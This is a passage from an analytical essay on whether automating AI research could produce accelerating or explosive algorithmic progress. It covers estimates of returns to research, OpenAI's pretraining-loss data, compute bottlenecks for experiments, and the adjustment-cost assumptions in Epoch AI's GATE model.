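*Pretraining* is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The whole process also includes later stages such as reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. A measure of pretraining alone leaves out the gains from these later stages, which account for much of the recent improvement, and this is a good reason to prefer the lower rows of the table.

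But the wider measure of progress should be compared with a wider measure of inputs. Laboratories also pay for data and for the practice environments used in reinforcement learning, and the three inputs include neither. Outsiders have hardly any estimates of this spending. If it grew faster than the other inputs, the return of 2.10 is too high. The tenfold progress may also include a one-time gain from the switch to reasoning models.

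The table also shows an inconsistency in GATE. Epoch AI lowered the starting growth of software efficiency to 70% a year, to reflect progress on every task instead of on tests, but kept the return at 1.25. If research input was tripling each year, 70% growth implies a return of about 0.48. Assuming that only some of the laboratories' research counts towards automating every task could justify the higher return, but the model's research input should then be smaller too.

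The first two rows come from other work by Gundlach and colleagues in 2025, who retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the results to frontier scale. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which 2,700-fold came from changes whose benefit depends on the amount of training computation. The remaining changes gave only a 2.6-fold gain, or 0.09 a year. If the numerator included only that gain and input tripled yearly, the return would be 0.08.

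Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the estimated return is as low as 0.08 because laboratories expected their training runs to keep growing, so their researchers looked for methods that work best at large scale. With computation fixed, the same researchers would have had reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, though we cannot tell from the historical record how many they would have found. Like Cunningham and colleagues, I would not take the estimate to mean that algorithmic research is close to useless without larger training runs.

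The estimates in the frontier-scale rows are reasonable for a model like GATE while the compute stock keeps growing. They may be too high if adjustment costs slow the growth of training runs, a link that GATE leaves out.

### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, provided a new kind of evidence by reporting the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. The measure is *log-perplexity*, which captures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. It fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the newest models.

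In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures, excluding an internal OpenAI model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. This raises the question of how progress could speed up so much if research had diminishing returns.

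This is partly because the first line is unusually flat. Most of the early decline in loss came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Loss fell by 0.23 in the little over four years between GPT-3.5 and the 2026 model that scored about 0.76. Since February, it has fallen about three times as fast as that longer average.

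Suppose OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining had been growing at the usual pace before 2026, which is 13.5-fold a year (threefold from algorithms and 4.5-fold from larger training runs). Under a standard scaling law, loss approaches a fixed floor as a power of effective compute, so a sevenfold steeper decline requires effective compute to grow at least seven times as fast. It would have to multiply by $13.5^7$, or about 80 million, every year, which nobody achieved. By this rough calculation, either OpenAI's base models fell far behind the usual pace before 2026, or loss on this dataset doesn't follow the standard law.

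The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives an account that fits the first possibility, in which OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then caught up on computation with a few larger runs. Applying delayed gains together can produce a large apparent acceleration even if the pace of research hasn't changed. If efficiency triples every year but a laboratory uses none of the gains for two years, then applies them all over the next six months along with the gains from those months, its measured efficiency rises 16-fold in half a year, a growth rate five times the underlying one. The stall also lowers the earlier slope, so the ratio between the slopes of the two lines would be larger still.

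OpenAI's own explanation is similar. The company attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computation, and a smaller part to automation, although AI helped design its most recent models.

The research equation also makes a delay between discovering improvements and using them much more likely than an abrupt jump in real research effort. With accumulated efficiency unchanged and a $\lambda$ of 0.4, research input has to rise about 130-fold to make efficiency grow seven times as fast, because $7^{1/0.4}\approx130$. Even with no duplication ($\lambda=1$), it has to rise sevenfold.

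### What the loss data leave out

Loss records only pretraining, and during OpenAI's plateau the company's researchers were making progress elsewhere. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's and noted that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reports his comparison with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

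| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, loss hardly changed while the score rose by 22 points. If a point means the same as on Epoch AI's original index, where doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points, the gain is equivalent to a 30-fold increase in training compute. Some of it came from compute used for reinforcement learning rather than from better algorithms. Still, growth accounting with loss as the numerator would give a return near zero for that period and a very large one for 2026, while a measure of the whole process would give a steadier return.

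The loss figures may also contain measurement errors. Thezvi mentions a concern that they do not correct for OpenAI's switch to a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer split the same text into 5% fewer tokens, equally good predictions would score 5% worse per token. At a loss of 0.9, that would add 0.045, about as much as the loss fell in two years at the pre-2026 rate, so the switch could have hidden real progress. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the whole curve may be an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Thezvi doubts that this explains the break.

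There is better evidence of a smaller acceleration at Anthropic. METR investigated the company with access to internal information and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR attributes most of this acceleration to AI systems doing AI research.

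In the research equation, a $\lambda$ of 0.4 means that doubling research output takes about 5.7 times the research input, before allowing for rising difficulty. If AI systems supplied the extra input, output would double with no change in the return. An analyst who counted only staff and chips would miss most of that input and conclude that the return had risen.

The 2026 data can be explained without a higher return to research. Delayed improvements and larger training runs can account for most of the break in loss at OpenAI, and added AI labour for most of the faster progress at Anthropic. The return, $\lambda/\phi$, could still have risen at either company, but testing for this would require figures on research input that neither has published.

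### Why better data would not settle everything

The most basic gap is the lack of reliable information on training compute, which outsiders have had little of since 2024. Researchers need it to separate algorithmic progress from the contribution of compute. The Chinese outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that people often overestimate the computation behind its models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and many took far fewer.

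Overestimates like this make algorithmic progress look slower than it is. Suppose outside estimates were accurate two years ago and are now three times too high. If measured progress were threefold a year, actual progress would be 5.2-fold, and a measured return of 1 would actually be 1.5. Overestimating by a constant factor would not affect these results, because the factor cancels out of the growth rate.

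Almost as little is known about research spending. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* recommends that policymakers consider requiring companies to report how they divide this spending among people, experiments and inference. Those figures would supply the weights in the formula for $g_R$. The other way to estimate $g_R$ is to adjust total spending for prices, but there is still no suitable price index.

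The error from the missing index has been tolerable during the spending boom but would become severe if spending growth slowed. Suppose spending triples each year, pay rises by 10%, and two thirds of spending goes to computation, whose price falls as fast as hardware efficiency rises in GATE. If software efficiency also triples each year, adjusting for both prices gives a return of 0.89. Adjusting for pay alone gives 1.10, which is not a serious difference by the standards of this field. If spending grew by only 30% a year, adjusting for pay alone would inflate the return by a factor of 2.3.

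Even with complete records from every laboratory, it would be hard to separate the effects of staff and experiments, because both have grown together. Suppose efficiency tripled each year while staff grew 2.5-fold and experiments 3.3-fold. The return would be 1.20 if only staff matter and 0.92 if only experiments matter. The two theories fit the past about equally well, but their predictions would differ greatly if laboratories kept hiring while the supply of chips stopped growing.

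Separating the effects of labour and computation requires varying them independently. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give research teams randomly chosen amounts of each. This would be expensive, so they also suggest replacing some of the human labour with AI labour to reduce the cost. Their cheapest proposal is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computation, or both.

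## When AI systems do the research

When people do all the research, a laboratory can increase its research input only by hiring or by buying more computation. Better algorithms also increase research input once AI systems do some of the work, because the same chips then supply more or better AI labour. That labour helps find the next improvement in algorithms, and the cycle repeats.

Cunningham and colleagues use the term *self-sustaining acceleration* for progress that keeps speeding up in this way with no growth in staff or chips. If the acceleration is strong enough to produce years of advances in months, it is a *software intelligence explosion*. Both require the feedback to be stronger than diminishing returns.

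### The condition for acceleration

Take the research equation without its ceiling, with $A$ for algorithmic efficiency and $R$ for research input:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A}=\theta R^{\lambda}A^{-\phi}$$

Suppose $R$ rises by $m$% for every 1% gain in efficiency, $A$. Then $R$ is proportional to $A^m$, and the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to $A^{\lambda m-\phi}$. Growth speeds up if $\lambda m$ is greater than $\phi$, or equivalently if $m$ times the return to research, $\lambda/\phi$, is greater than 1.

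Cunningham and colleagues split $m$ into two steps. Better algorithms raise the capability of AI systems, $C$, and more capable systems raise research input:

$$\frac{\lambda}{\phi}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

Here $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is the percentage rise in capability from 1% more efficiency, and $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is the percentage rise in research input from 1% more capability. If the product is below 1, each improvement adds less research input than the next improvement requires, and progress slows.

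A return just above 1 is therefore enough only if research input rises one for one with efficiency. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* assumes this for the case where AI systems do all the research. If an algorithm halves the computation needed to run an AI researcher, a laboratory can run twice as many on the same chips. More efficient training produces more capable systems instead of more of them, so the one-for-one rule then also requires the gain in ability to be worth a proportional gain in numbers. The paper describes this further assumption as potentially questionable.

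While people still do most of the work, $m$ is much lower. If AI systems and people are perfect substitutes and AI supplies a quarter of all research labour, a 1% gain in efficiency adds only 0.25% to the total, so acceleration needs a return above 4. Among the central estimates in the previous section, only the 4.4 based on staff numbers across the whole AI sector exceeds 4.

### Fifteen per cent against nine

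Cunningham and colleagues put numbers into the condition, measuring capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Efficiency has to grow by about 15% to add one point, if better algorithms raise the score as much as an equal gain in training compute. (This and the other percentages in the calibration are continuous growth rates.) With a return of 1, research input has to grow as fast as efficiency to keep progress steady. So one more point has to raise research input by about 15%:

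$$\varepsilon_{R,C}>\frac{1}{1\times6.5}\approx0.15$$

The value 6.5 for $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ comes from the 4.5 points that each doubling of training compute adds. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have needed to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

Each point raises productivity by an estimated 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies from that time did not show conclusively that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic staff were reporting a fourfold gain in productivity. Attributing that gain to the 16 points gives $\ln4/16$, or about 0.09 per point. The product in the condition is then about 0.56, a little over half of what acceleration requires. Meeting the threshold would have taken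 an almost twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it comes from staff rating their own productivity. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points. Even an accurate figure for engineers would overstate the effect on research, because research also depends on experiments.

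But the effect of a point has probably been rising, and an average over 16 points would not show that. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last nine points, each would have added 15%.

The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate because it varies with the return to research. It falls to 8%, below the 9% estimate, at a return of 1.89, which is Ho and Whitfill's central figure for language models. It rises to 31% at a return of 0.5. The conclusion that AI research is not yet self-sustaining therefore depends on both the survey and a return close to 1.

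Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ without surveys, which is to multiply the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems by $\gamma$, a measure of how well greater capability makes up for running fewer of them. Estimates of $\gamma$ from older data range from 0.15 to 0.3. At 0.3, running AI systems would have to take up more than half of research spending to reach the threshold, and at 0.15 even devoting all research spending to it would fall just short. Laboratories do not publish this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with the shares for staff and experiments.

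The same range gives some support to the one-for-one rule. If AI systems supplied all research input, $m$ would be $6.5\gamma$, or between about 1 and 2.

### What AI systems contribute so far

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites Anthropic's own figures, which show that AI systems completed 1% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. AI systems' judgement seems to be improving as well as their coding. In a comparison of research decisions cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

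AI systems do best where a computer can score the result. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* gives the example of TTT-Discover, a method that in January 2026 beat the best human versions of a low-level program used in the protein-structure system AlphaFold by more than 15%. The experts who had set the task said its strategy resembled that of the best humans, but with better execution.

The same article finds deeper contributions from people in the nanoGPT speedrun, a public effort to train a small language model as fast as possible. In October 2024, for example, human researchers introduced Muon, a new training method that cut training time by 21%.

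METR has used the speedrun to compare what people and AI agents achieve for the same money. Human labour costs about 2,500 dollars for each 1% gain in speed. Agents find their first improvements more cheaply, but their progress roughly levels off once a run has cost a few thousand dollars. In the apple-picking model, agents quickly collect every improvement within their reach, and more spending then adds little until a more capable AI model can reach higher.

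Results on open-ended research are weaker. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two cases in which agents worked on the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Trehan and Chopra (2026), cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found weaknesses in four attempts at autonomous research, both in execution and in research taste, the judgement of which ideas are worth pursuing. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* adds that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

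These results cover few questions, but they suggest that $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ varies widely across kinds of research. If AI speeds up only the parts of research that a computer can check, the other parts will eventually limit overall progress.

### Two conditions instead of one

Tadepalli builds this limit into a model. Research consists of many tasks that complement one another, and AI can do a share $\alpha$ of them. *Capability* means that share, and *efficiency* means how much AI labour a chip supplies on the tasks AI can do. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output can rise to at most

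$$(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

times what the human researchers would produce alone. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks, $\sigma$, of 0.61, the limit is about 6 when AI can do half the tasks and about 370 when it can do 90%.

Efficiency gains alone can't produce a software intelligence explosion because of this limit, and capability gains alone can't either, because a fixed amount of AI labour has to spread over more tasks. Both have to improve fast enough. Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each, and both returns have to be above 1.

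The efficiency return is 1.07, as in the previous section. The capability return, which measures how fast research raises the limit, has a central value of 3.45. Tadepalli bases it on METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. He estimates from the lengths of METR's 96 tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people.

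Both returns were above 1 in 49% of simulations that varied the inputs across their plausible ranges. Tadepalli does not treat this figure as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations, so it is the more likely obstacle in the model.

The capability return is the less certain of the two because it assumes that AI research differs from METR's software and research tasks only in length. If open-ended questions stay difficult for AI even as it becomes able to complete longer tasks, the share of tasks it can do will rise more slowly than Tadepalli estimates.

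Tadepalli's calculation and the one by Cunningham and colleagues concern different times, so his result is not necessarily more favourable to an explosion than their 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues measure the feedback while people still do much of the work, whereas Tadepalli works out where it leads as the human share shrinks towards zero. As that happens, research input comes to rise one for one with efficiency if capability keeps up.

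### How fast the acceleration would be

Passing the threshold does not by itself make progress fast. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* models full automation with averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, which are 1.40 for $\lambda$ and 1.01 for $\phi$. Growth is then proportional to $A^{0.39}$, so each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months.

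This speed depends on the difference between $\lambda$ and $\phi$, while the threshold depends on their ratio. A $\lambda$ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, the opposite of what happens when researchers duplicate each other's work. If $\lambda$ is instead 0.4, the value GATE uses for research labour, and the ratio stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about four and a half years. Efficiency would also have to rise about a billion-fold in that time, compared with about 370-fold in the paper's case. GATE's default ceiling for software, 10,000 times the 2025 level, would end the acceleration long before efficiency rose that far.

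Even a constant $\lambda$ may overstate the gains from adding researchers. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that in the standard equation, each doubling of researchers gives the same proportional gain, however many there already are. In practice, extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into useful tasks, run them at the same time and combine the results.

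Each round of improvement also takes a minimum amount of time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time a round takes the *generation time*. He shows that capability can become infinite at a finite date, as it does in many of these models, only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Frontier training runs can take three months or more. If the generation time stayed at three months, growth could still be faster than exponential, but there would be only four generations a year. Laboratories can shorten the generation time by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, though nobody knows how far that can go.

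### Experiments need chips

Another objection is that AI researchers, like human ones, have to test their ideas, and that tests need computation which better reasoning cannot replace. Economists represent this with a production function for research input:

$$R=\left(\tfrac12E^{\rho}+\tfrac12L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},\qquad\rho=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

$E$ is the computation available for experiments, $L$ is the combined research labour of people and AI systems, and $\sigma$ is now the elasticity of substitution between $E$ and $L$. The equal weights are only for illustration. The table shows how research input changes when labour grows and computation for experiments stays fixed.

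| Elasticity of substitution | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.83 | 6.0× | 15× | 32× |
| 1 | 10× | 100× | No limit |
| 2 | 30× | 2,550× | No limit |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the conditions for an explosion when AI can fully replace human researchers. If $\sigma$ is above 1, a return above 1 is enough. If $\sigma$ is exactly 1, the return multiplied by labour's weight has to be above 1, so with equal weights the return has to be above 2. If $\sigma$ is below 1, research input has a ceiling, and growth must eventually slow unless $\phi$ is negative. But with a negative $\phi$, a fixed team of human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

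Progress can still accelerate for a while under a ceiling, but this requires a higher return to research as labour grows. At an elasticity of 0.83, once labour has grown 100-fold, another 1% of labour adds only about 0.28% to research input, so progress keeps accelerating only if the return is above 3.5.

To estimate $\sigma$, Whitfill and Wu studied how four laboratories (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the laboratories shifted their spending strongly towards it, as they would if the two were good substitutes. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, which would make an explosion possible.

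The answer reverses if the useful input is the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than researchers' pay. The estimated elasticity is then −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

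Neither estimate is conclusive. There are only 27 observations, one for each laboratory and year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, that research used a third as much computation as training at every laboratory in every year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used nine times as much computation as its final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio would affect the elasticity if the true ratio changed over the decade, but not if the error was constant.

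The higher estimate has a problem too. Accounting for the size of training runs changed it completely, which should not have happened if the estimate came from the right model.

### Forethought's reply

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research group Forethought, disputes critics' use of $\sigma$ values from other industries. One estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7, which in the formula above would limit research to about six times its present pace. Forethought objects that studies estimating $\sigma$ usually cover only about a twofold change in the ratio of labour to capital, while a software intelligence explosion would change it by several factors of ten. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster.

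Forethought's most direct argument is that better algorithms reduce the computing each experiment needs, so a laboratory can run more experiments on the same chips. Critics can reply that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs matter, and that those runs become more efficient at the same rate. Forethought answers that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

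That is good evidence against an elasticity near zero. It is much weaker evidence against an elasticity of 0.7 or 0.8, because the number of researchers rose steeply in the same decade and could have made up for the shortage.

Forethought concludes that $\sigma$ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. This range depends largely on its judgement that unlimited, extremely able researchers would be implausibly slow if they sped up progress less than tenfold, since they could design better experiments, run them at a smaller scale and stop failures early.

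Forethought also treats the formula's output as the pace of progress. If it is instead treated as research input, as in Whitfill and Wu's model, duplication reduces the gain further. With a $\lambda$ of 0.4, a 32-fold rise in input makes progress only four times faster.

It estimates an overall 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. This increase is ten times GATE's default ceiling for software, so GATE rules it out by assumption.

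### When slow construction slows research

If experiments limit research, delays in building data centres also delay better algorithms. In the previous section's example, people account for a third of research input and experiments for the rest, and the total triples each year. If slow construction cuts growth in computation for experiments from 3.3-fold to 1.5-fold a year, research input grows only 1.8-fold. At a return of 1, software progress eventually slows from threefold to 1.8-fold a year. This assumes an elasticity of 1. With a lower elasticity, research input would grow closer to 1.5-fold a year.

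GATE does not link research input to the supply of chips, because it measures that input in dollars. Its planner can avoid the extra cost of building computing capacity quickly by shifting money to software research, but this helps less if the researchers are AI systems that need the same scarce chips.

How much slow construction holds back research depends on why experiments matter. If research needs a certain total amount of computation, slow construction holds it back directly. If it needs experiments close in size to the largest training runs, slow construction does much less harm, because it also limits the size of those runs. A laboratory that always divides its chips in the same proportions can run the same number of near-frontier experiments whether it has 10,000 chips or a million. Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate therefore counts against an intelligence explosion with a fixed number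 of chips, but it does not imply that slower construction makes experiments scarcer.

### Linked sectors and the money for more chips

Over a longer period, the number and quality of chips can change, and AI can also help to design and manufacture them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors in which progress in one raises productivity in the others.

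Growth can accelerate in two sectors that improve together, even if it would slow in either one alone. Suppose a 1% rise in the level of either software or hardware technology increases the absolute amount of progress per year by 0.8% in that sector and 0.3% in the other. Software alone cannot sustain its growth rate, because each 1% rise in its level increases its yearly progress by only 0.8%. But if both levels rise by 1%, yearly progress in each sector rises by 1.1%, so both growth rates increase.

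In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough. Ord's point about generation time also applies here, so the result is better evidence that growth could accelerate than that it would reach any particular level in six years.

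Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each feedback loop could sustain acceleration alone: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The loops with higher odds are also slower, because they usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

The other channel in the model of Davidson and colleagues is economic. More capable AI raises output, which pays for more chips and research. GATE includes this loop but leaves out the direct one, in which AI systems make research more productive.

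The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues gives an idea of how strong the economic loop has to be. Let $\varepsilon_{Y,C}$ be the proportional rise in output from one more point of capability. Leaving out data, and keeping a return of 1 with computation as two thirds of research input, their condition becomes

$$0.56+6.5\,\varepsilon_{Y,C}\left(1+\tfrac23\right)>1$$

The 0.56 is the estimated feedback through research since coding agents arrived. The 1 in the brackets represents larger training runs, and the two thirds represents more computation for research. Acceleration then requires each point to raise output by about 4%.

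Across the whole economy, a 4% gain per point would have nearly doubled output over the 16 points since early 2025. But in a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

AI may also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming equally useful elsewhere. Algorithmic progress could then accelerate while $\varepsilon_{Y,C}$ stayed low. GATE cannot represent this, because in the model a gain in software efficiency counts equally towards every task in the economy.

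If output in the formula stands for a single AI company's budget, the 4% looks easy to reach. The budget would have to nearly double over 16 points, while AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. Much of their spending also comes from investors, who may pay for expected capabilities before any revenue arrives. But the formula assumes that doubling the budget doubles the number of new chips it buys. That may hold for one company, but when all of them expand at once, they compete for the same chips, sites and electricity. Rapid construction then costs more, which weakens the loop.

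## The rising cost of installing computing capacity quickly

When AI companies all expand at once, they have to pay suppliers for extra shifts, rushed deliveries and a place ahead of other customers. These are external adjustment costs, which a firm pays to somebody else. Adjustment costs are internal when, for example, a firm moves its own staff from production to installation or stops a production line to fit new machines. GATE's adjustment cost for computing capacity is mainly external, because Epoch AI justifies it by pointing to how hard it is to expand the chip supply chain.

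### Why firms spread investment over time

In the theory that Lucas, Gould and others developed in the 1960s, adjustment costs are *convex*, so each extra unit installed in a year costs more than the one before. Suppose a company wants 100 more units of capacity at a base price of one dollar each, and installing *n* units in a year adds a premium of *n*²/200 dollars. Installing all 100 units in one year costs 150 dollars. Installing 50 a year for two years costs 125 dollars, and 25 a year for four years costs 112.50 dollars. The company won't delay installation indefinitely, because it earns nothing from capacity it doesn't yet have.

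This result depends on convexity. If every unit carried the same premium, waiting would save nothing and the company would buy everything at once. If each project had a fixed cost, the company would let its needs build up and invest in occasional large bursts. Individual factories invest this way, but Groth (2005), in *Estimating UK capital adjustment costs*, cites evidence that these bursts matter little for a whole industry, where a convex formula works well. It may work less well for AI data centres, since a handful of companies do much of the building.

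Under Abel's rule, a firm should invest until the marginal cost of installation, divided by the base price, equals *marginal q*. Marginal q is the value of one more installed unit divided by the same base price, which excludes any premium. Economists can't observe marginal q directly, but Tobin's q, the market value of a firm divided by the replacement cost of its capital, is easier to measure. Fumio Hayashi showed in 1982 that the two are equal for a firm without market power if doubling all its inputs and investment exactly doubles both its output and its adjustment costs. GATE's cost formulas scale in this way, so doubling the stock allows twice the additions at the same unit cost.

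### Other reasons capacity is expensive or scarce

An adjustment cost is only the part of the price that would disappear if capacity were built more slowly. If a chip costs 60,000 dollars instead of 30,000 no matter how long the buyer waits, the difference is not an adjustment cost. In GATE, it lowers hardware efficiency, $H$.

Depreciation also does not depend on how fast the stock grew. The failure data behind GATE's 30% rate imply a slightly higher one, because an average life of 2.8 years means that about 36% of chips fail each year. But the Titan supercomputer's 2017 replacement chips lasted longer, often more than three years. *GATE* gives technological obsolescence as a second reason for the high rate, but this is questionable because an old chip performs as many operations as it did when new, and the model already counts the advantage of newer chips through $H$. Obsolescence reduces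 the compute stock only when owners switch off working chips, for instance to free electricity for better ones.

A physical limit restricts how large the stock can usefully become, not how quickly it can grow. GATE's limit comes from waste heat. If $Q$ is the installed stock and $Q_{\max}$ is the limit, the usable stock is

$$\tilde Q=\left(\frac1Q+\frac1{Q_{\max}}\right)^{-1}$$

When the stock of computing capacity is a tenth of the limit, $Q_{\max}$, 91% of it is usable, and when it reaches the limit, only half is. Epoch AI sets $Q_{\max}$ at $2\times10^{38}$ operations a year by multiplying the best energy efficiency it thinks is possible with present chip technology, $5\times10^{15}$ operations per joule, by 1% of the heat the Earth gives off in a year. That allows computing to use about a hundred times as much energy as the world uses today. The model starts with $10^{28}$ operations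 a year for running AI, so the stock would have to double 34 times to reach the limit, or 23 times if the limit were $8\times10^{34}$, the bottom of the plausible range. The limit therefore has almost no effect on the first decades of a simulation.

*Irreversibility* means that an investor cannot turn capital back into money. GATE includes it by ruling out negative investment, so the compute stock can shrink only through depreciation. Irreversibility makes investors hesitate when they might later regret building, whereas adjustment costs slow them even when they are certain to want the capacity. At GATE's default settings, the planner knows the future, so irreversibility gives it no reason to wait.

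### The quadratic cost of ordinary capital

For buildings, machines and other ordinary capital, GATE uses the standard convex formula:

$$I_K=I_k+\frac{a_K I_k^2}{2K}$$

$I_k$ is the value of the capital installed, $I_K$ is the total cost, and $K$ is the existing stock. The *adjustment timescale*, $a_K$, is one year by default. If $z$ is the capital installed in a year as a share of the stock, the average unit costs $1+a_Kz/2$ times its base price and the last unit costs $1+a_Kz$ times. At the default timescale, replacing the 6.5% of ordinary capital that wears out each year carries an average premium of about 3%. Installing as much capital in a year as already exists carries an average premium of 50%.

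The documentation gives a much higher figure. It states that with a timescale of one year and quadratic costs, investing 100% of the stock in a year loses about 70% of the investment. To check this, set total spending equal to the stock:

$$z+\frac{z^2}{2}=1\quad\Rightarrow\quad z=\sqrt3-1\approx0.73$$

So about 73% of the spending becomes capital and 27% goes to adjustment costs. If "investing 100%" instead means installing new capital equal to 100% of the stock, total spending is 150% of the stock and a third of it goes to adjustment costs. Neither reading puts the share lost at 70%, and Epoch AI probably confused the share kept with the share lost. The mistake is in the description, not the equation, so it doesn't affect the simulations. It could still mislead users who choose a timescale from the description, and *GATE* repeats it for both kinds of capital.

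The default of one year rests loosely on two studies. Groth used data on 34 British industries from 1970 to 2000, and Epoch AI takes from this work a range of 1 to 3 for $a_K$. But Groth's formula has different units. It makes adjustment raise a firm's *variable costs* (labour and materials) by the proportion

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\left(\frac{I}{K}\right)^2$$

where $I$ is investment and $\beta$ measures how costly adjustment is. The parameters $\beta$ and $a_K$ are equal only if a year's variable costs happen to equal the value of the capital stock.

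Another of Groth's results is easier to compare with GATE: 1% more investment reduces *value added* (output minus purchased materials and services) by about 0.055%. In GATE's formula, 1% more investment raises adjustment costs by 1% of $a_KI_k^2/K$. The model's starting capital stock is 450 trillion dollars, and the world saves roughly 30 trillion dollars, about 27% of its 110 trillion dollars of output. To match the British result, $a_K$ must therefore be about 3, three times the default.

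Later estimates also suggest that the default $a_K$ is low. *Quantifying UK Capital Adjustment Costs* (Groth, 2008) estimates that a 1% rise in Tobin's q increases investment by 2.5%. In GATE, a 1% rise in marginal q would increase investment by about 16% when the economy is only replacing worn-out capital. The difference matters little in normal times, since an $a_K$ of 3 would raise the premium on replacement from 3% to only about 10%. It matters more during an investment boom, when installing as much capital in a year as already exists would cost 2.5 times the base price instead of 1.5 times.

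The second study, Groth and Khan's *Investment Adjustment Costs* (2010), does not support the default at all. Epoch AI cites it for a range of roughly 0.1 to 10, but it estimates the cost of changing investment from one year to the next, not the cost of investing a lot relative to the existing stock.

### GATE's formula for computing capacity

The formula for compute has the same structure but rises more steeply:

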